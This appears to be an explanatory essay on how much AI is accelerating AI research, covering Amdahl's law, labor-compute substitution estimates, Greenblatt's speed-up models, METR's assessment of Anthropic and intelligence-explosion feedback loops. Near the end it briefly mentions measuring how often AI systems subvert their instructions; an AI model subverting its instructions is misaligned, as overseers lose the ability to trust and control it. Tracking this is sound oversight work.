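Researchers can work on other projects while they wait, as Ziegler did at OpenAI, so a lab's total output may grow by more than the speedup on any single project. This works only while there are enough chips, since five times as many similar projects need five times as much computing. The agents also need chips, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for experiments and computing for running AI models as separate inputs to better algorithms, and a shortage of either could slow progress.

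People also change which projects they attempt when code becomes quicker to write. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Amdahl's law assumes that research always needs code and other work in the same proportions. If that were true and coding had taken half the time, code output could at most have doubled, because even spending all their time on the other work would only have doubled it. Kwa concludes that researchers must be using more code relative to other work. For instance, they might test an idea they would once have had to think through.

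Kwa's simplest model allows for this:

U = M^β

M is the factor by which code output increases, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and U is the factor by which a researcher's total output increases. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, U is 2.8, which is above Amdahl's limit of 2. The result hardly changes if code substitutes for other work more or less easily than this model assumes.

M is the weak point because lines of code measure only quantity. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed change as without it. Adjusting for a middle value in that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People at METR also produce code they would never have written by hand, for example to redo a project's statistics completely for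 one sanity check. Kwa's central estimate, which counts only help from coding agents, is about 2.5, though some colleagues disagree with its assumptions.

A survey by METR (2026) separates gains in speed from gains in value. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to build a chart tool that would have taken a person eight hours. The agent works 48 times as fast as the person, but if the tool saves its user only half an hour, the net gain is 20 minutes.

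Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using an AI model that METR assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compares only these two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either is than working without AI. It also tests only engineering toward a fixed goal, not the choice of project.

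### Can labor replace computing power?

Two inputs are substitutes if a company can easily replace some of one with more of the other, as with butter and margarine, and complements if each is of little use without the other, as with left and right shoes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how strongly companies shift from one input to the other when their relative price changes. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

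Suppose a lab gets ten times as much research labor from AI but no more computing for experiments. If the two inputs start with equal weight, a standard model gives these results:

| σ | Research output with 10 times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | None |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compared how much computing each lab used per employee with the cost of employees relative to computing.

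Whitfill and Wu took their headcounts from PitchBook, a business data company, and the counts included operations and product staff as well as researchers and engineers. This causes no bias if research staff stayed a constant share of the company, but if other teams grew faster than research, Whitfill and Wu understated how much computing each researcher gained.

They got two very different answers. When they measured computing in arithmetic operations, σ was 2.58, which makes labor and computing substitutes. Operations had become much cheaper relative to wages, and labs had responded by buying far more of them per employee.

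When they measured computing by the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest model, σ was −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements, though their model doesn't allow negative values. Each operation had become cheaper, but the number needed for the largest models had grown faster than the price fell, so a full-size experiment cost more. If operations become ten times cheaper while the largest model needs a hundred times as many, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't replace the experiments with people.

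The choice between the two depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, automating the engineering lets them run a larger number of useful experiments. But if experiments have to grow with the models, a shortage of computing power soon limits what the extra labor can do.

Neither estimate is strong. Both rely on only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it effectively keeps the number of full-size experiments constant.

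### Faster labor and faster progress

A lab's researchers can work three times as fast without its models improving three times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research distinguishes these two speedups in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. He says AI accelerates a company's research labor Y times if it is as useful as having every employee work Y times faster, given a budget for running the AI equal to total salaries. The baseline is having only the AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023.

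Greenblatt roughly estimated that tripling the speed of labor would make overall progress 1.6 times as fast. The estimate assumes that two fifths of progress comes from software and the rest from more computing. Limited computing for experiments takes away a quarter of the extra speed, so software improves 2.5 times as fast instead of 3. Overall progress is then

3/5 + 2/5 × 2.5 = 1.6

Greenblatt expected progress to be about 3.2 times as fast if labor were ten times as fast, because computing would limit researchers more.

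A commenter pointed out that Greenblatt's measure covers only work that employees would otherwise do. It would therefore largely miss the effect of an AI system that was mediocre at people's normal tasks but so good at mass-producing practice environments that models improved rapidly.

Greenblatt later used a different model, in which software progress depends on

labor^0.55 × computing for research^0.45

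Under the formula, progress doubles when labor becomes 3.5 times as fast and computing is held constant. In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in their output. If labor had accelerated that much, progress would have slightly more than doubled under the formula, but Anthropic said in April that AI's effect on its progress was well short of a sustained doubling. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asked the company to publish the survey question and say how much it thought labor had accelerated.

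The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes an automated coder from an automated researcher for similar reasons. An automated coder can do all of a lab's programming, but people still choose the experiments and interpret them. If that takes 20% of their time, research can speed up at most 5 times, however good the coder becomes. An automated researcher takes over the remaining 20%. It can also choose better experiments, which saves computing. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 did this and matched the experts with less than half the computing.

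Full automation would also create a feedback loop. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which can improve the software further. Progress accelerates if r, the return to research, is above 1, meaning that doubling labor more than doubles efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, so progress would speed up as long as nothing else held it back. An automated coder alone would not create this loop, because the lab would still have to wait for people's decisions.

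### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It is the most direct outside measurement at any lab so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

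The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it thought the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

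METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace of progress doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. METR's earlier period included both kinds of model, so the move to reasoning models could explain some of the difference.

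More computing for experiments could also explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab with faster researchers should give them proportionally more computing. In Greenblatt's formula, if labor and computing grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain. AI's direct share of the acceleration would then be 44% (55% of METR's 80%). Ruling out training computing as a cause doesn't rule out computing for experiments, which uses a separate share of a lab's chips. However, if Anthropic bought the extra computing only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still caused the whole gain, directly or indirectly.

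Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a report published in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Outside expectations had been lower. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

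METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled how large the acceleration was.

If progress has doubled, Anthropic's researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that software would have to improve two to three times as fast, since it is only one source of progress. If labor and computing matter equally for software, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Kwa gets 3.5 for the same doubling, without separating software from overall progress or accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

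Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up or thereabouts, which is close to Cotra's figure. But self-reports are weak evidence. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Developers now have more experience with AI and far better tools, but they may still misjudge the size of a large gain.

### Are computing and judgment firm limits?

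There is a good case that automating the engineering would leave the main limits on AI research in place. Training runs can take three months or more, so a lab that has to learn from one before starting the next can complete only about four a year, however quickly agents write the code. Judgment could also become scarcer relative to everything else, because if agents run ten times as many experiments, somebody has to interpret ten times as many results. In April 2026, Anthropic described its acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

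Yet labs can use automated engineering to get around these limits. Whitfill and Wu point out that researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully and test ideas on smaller models first. Engineers can also get more out of the chips a lab already has. Meta's new training method raised the estimated share of time that 100,000 chips spent on useful work from 44% to 80%, which had a similar effect to adding about 80,000 chips. Labs can also repeatedly improve an existing model through post-training instead of waiting for a new pretraining run.

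The limit that human judgment puts on the speedup can also rise. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. By Amdahl's law, cutting that share from 20% to 10% raises the maximum speedup from 5 times to 10 times. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether that would become the main limit.

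METR's results support the more optimistic view for now. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's progress seems to have roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Labs have also probably made the easiest savings first, so the next doubling could need more compute than the last. Experiments that give useful answers only at full scale are the hardest to avoid, and the published data don't show how common they are.

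### What labs could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Six of them bear directly on the speed-up:

| Metric | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | The hours behind p | Somebody has to track the hours |
| Randomized comparisons of people and AI | How well AI does the same task | Trials take a lot of effort |
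| Staff surveys | Perceived gains across many tasks | People misjudge their own speed |
| Researcher headcount | The amount of human labor | The total depends on who counts |
| Distribution of computing | How much goes to experiments | Labs treat it as a commercial secret |
| Computing and other capital as a share of spending | The balance between capital and labor | Prices and wages also affect it |

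Other metrics concern oversight, such as how often labs use AI for high-stakes decisions and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. The first metric also helps show whether automation has spread from coding to judgment.

Public sources let outsiders estimate only headcount and the distribution of computing, and headcount is the least informative measure of how much AI speeds up the work. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

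Records of how researchers spend their time would be the most useful new data, because they would also show how well code can replace other research work. Suppose that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and that code output has since grown eightfold. If coding still takes half their time, each hour produces eight times as much code, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, is about 1. If coding has fallen to 17% of their time, each hour produces about 23 times as much code, and σ is about 0.5. In that case, the work that agents can't do limits researchers much more, and making agents faster at coding would help less.
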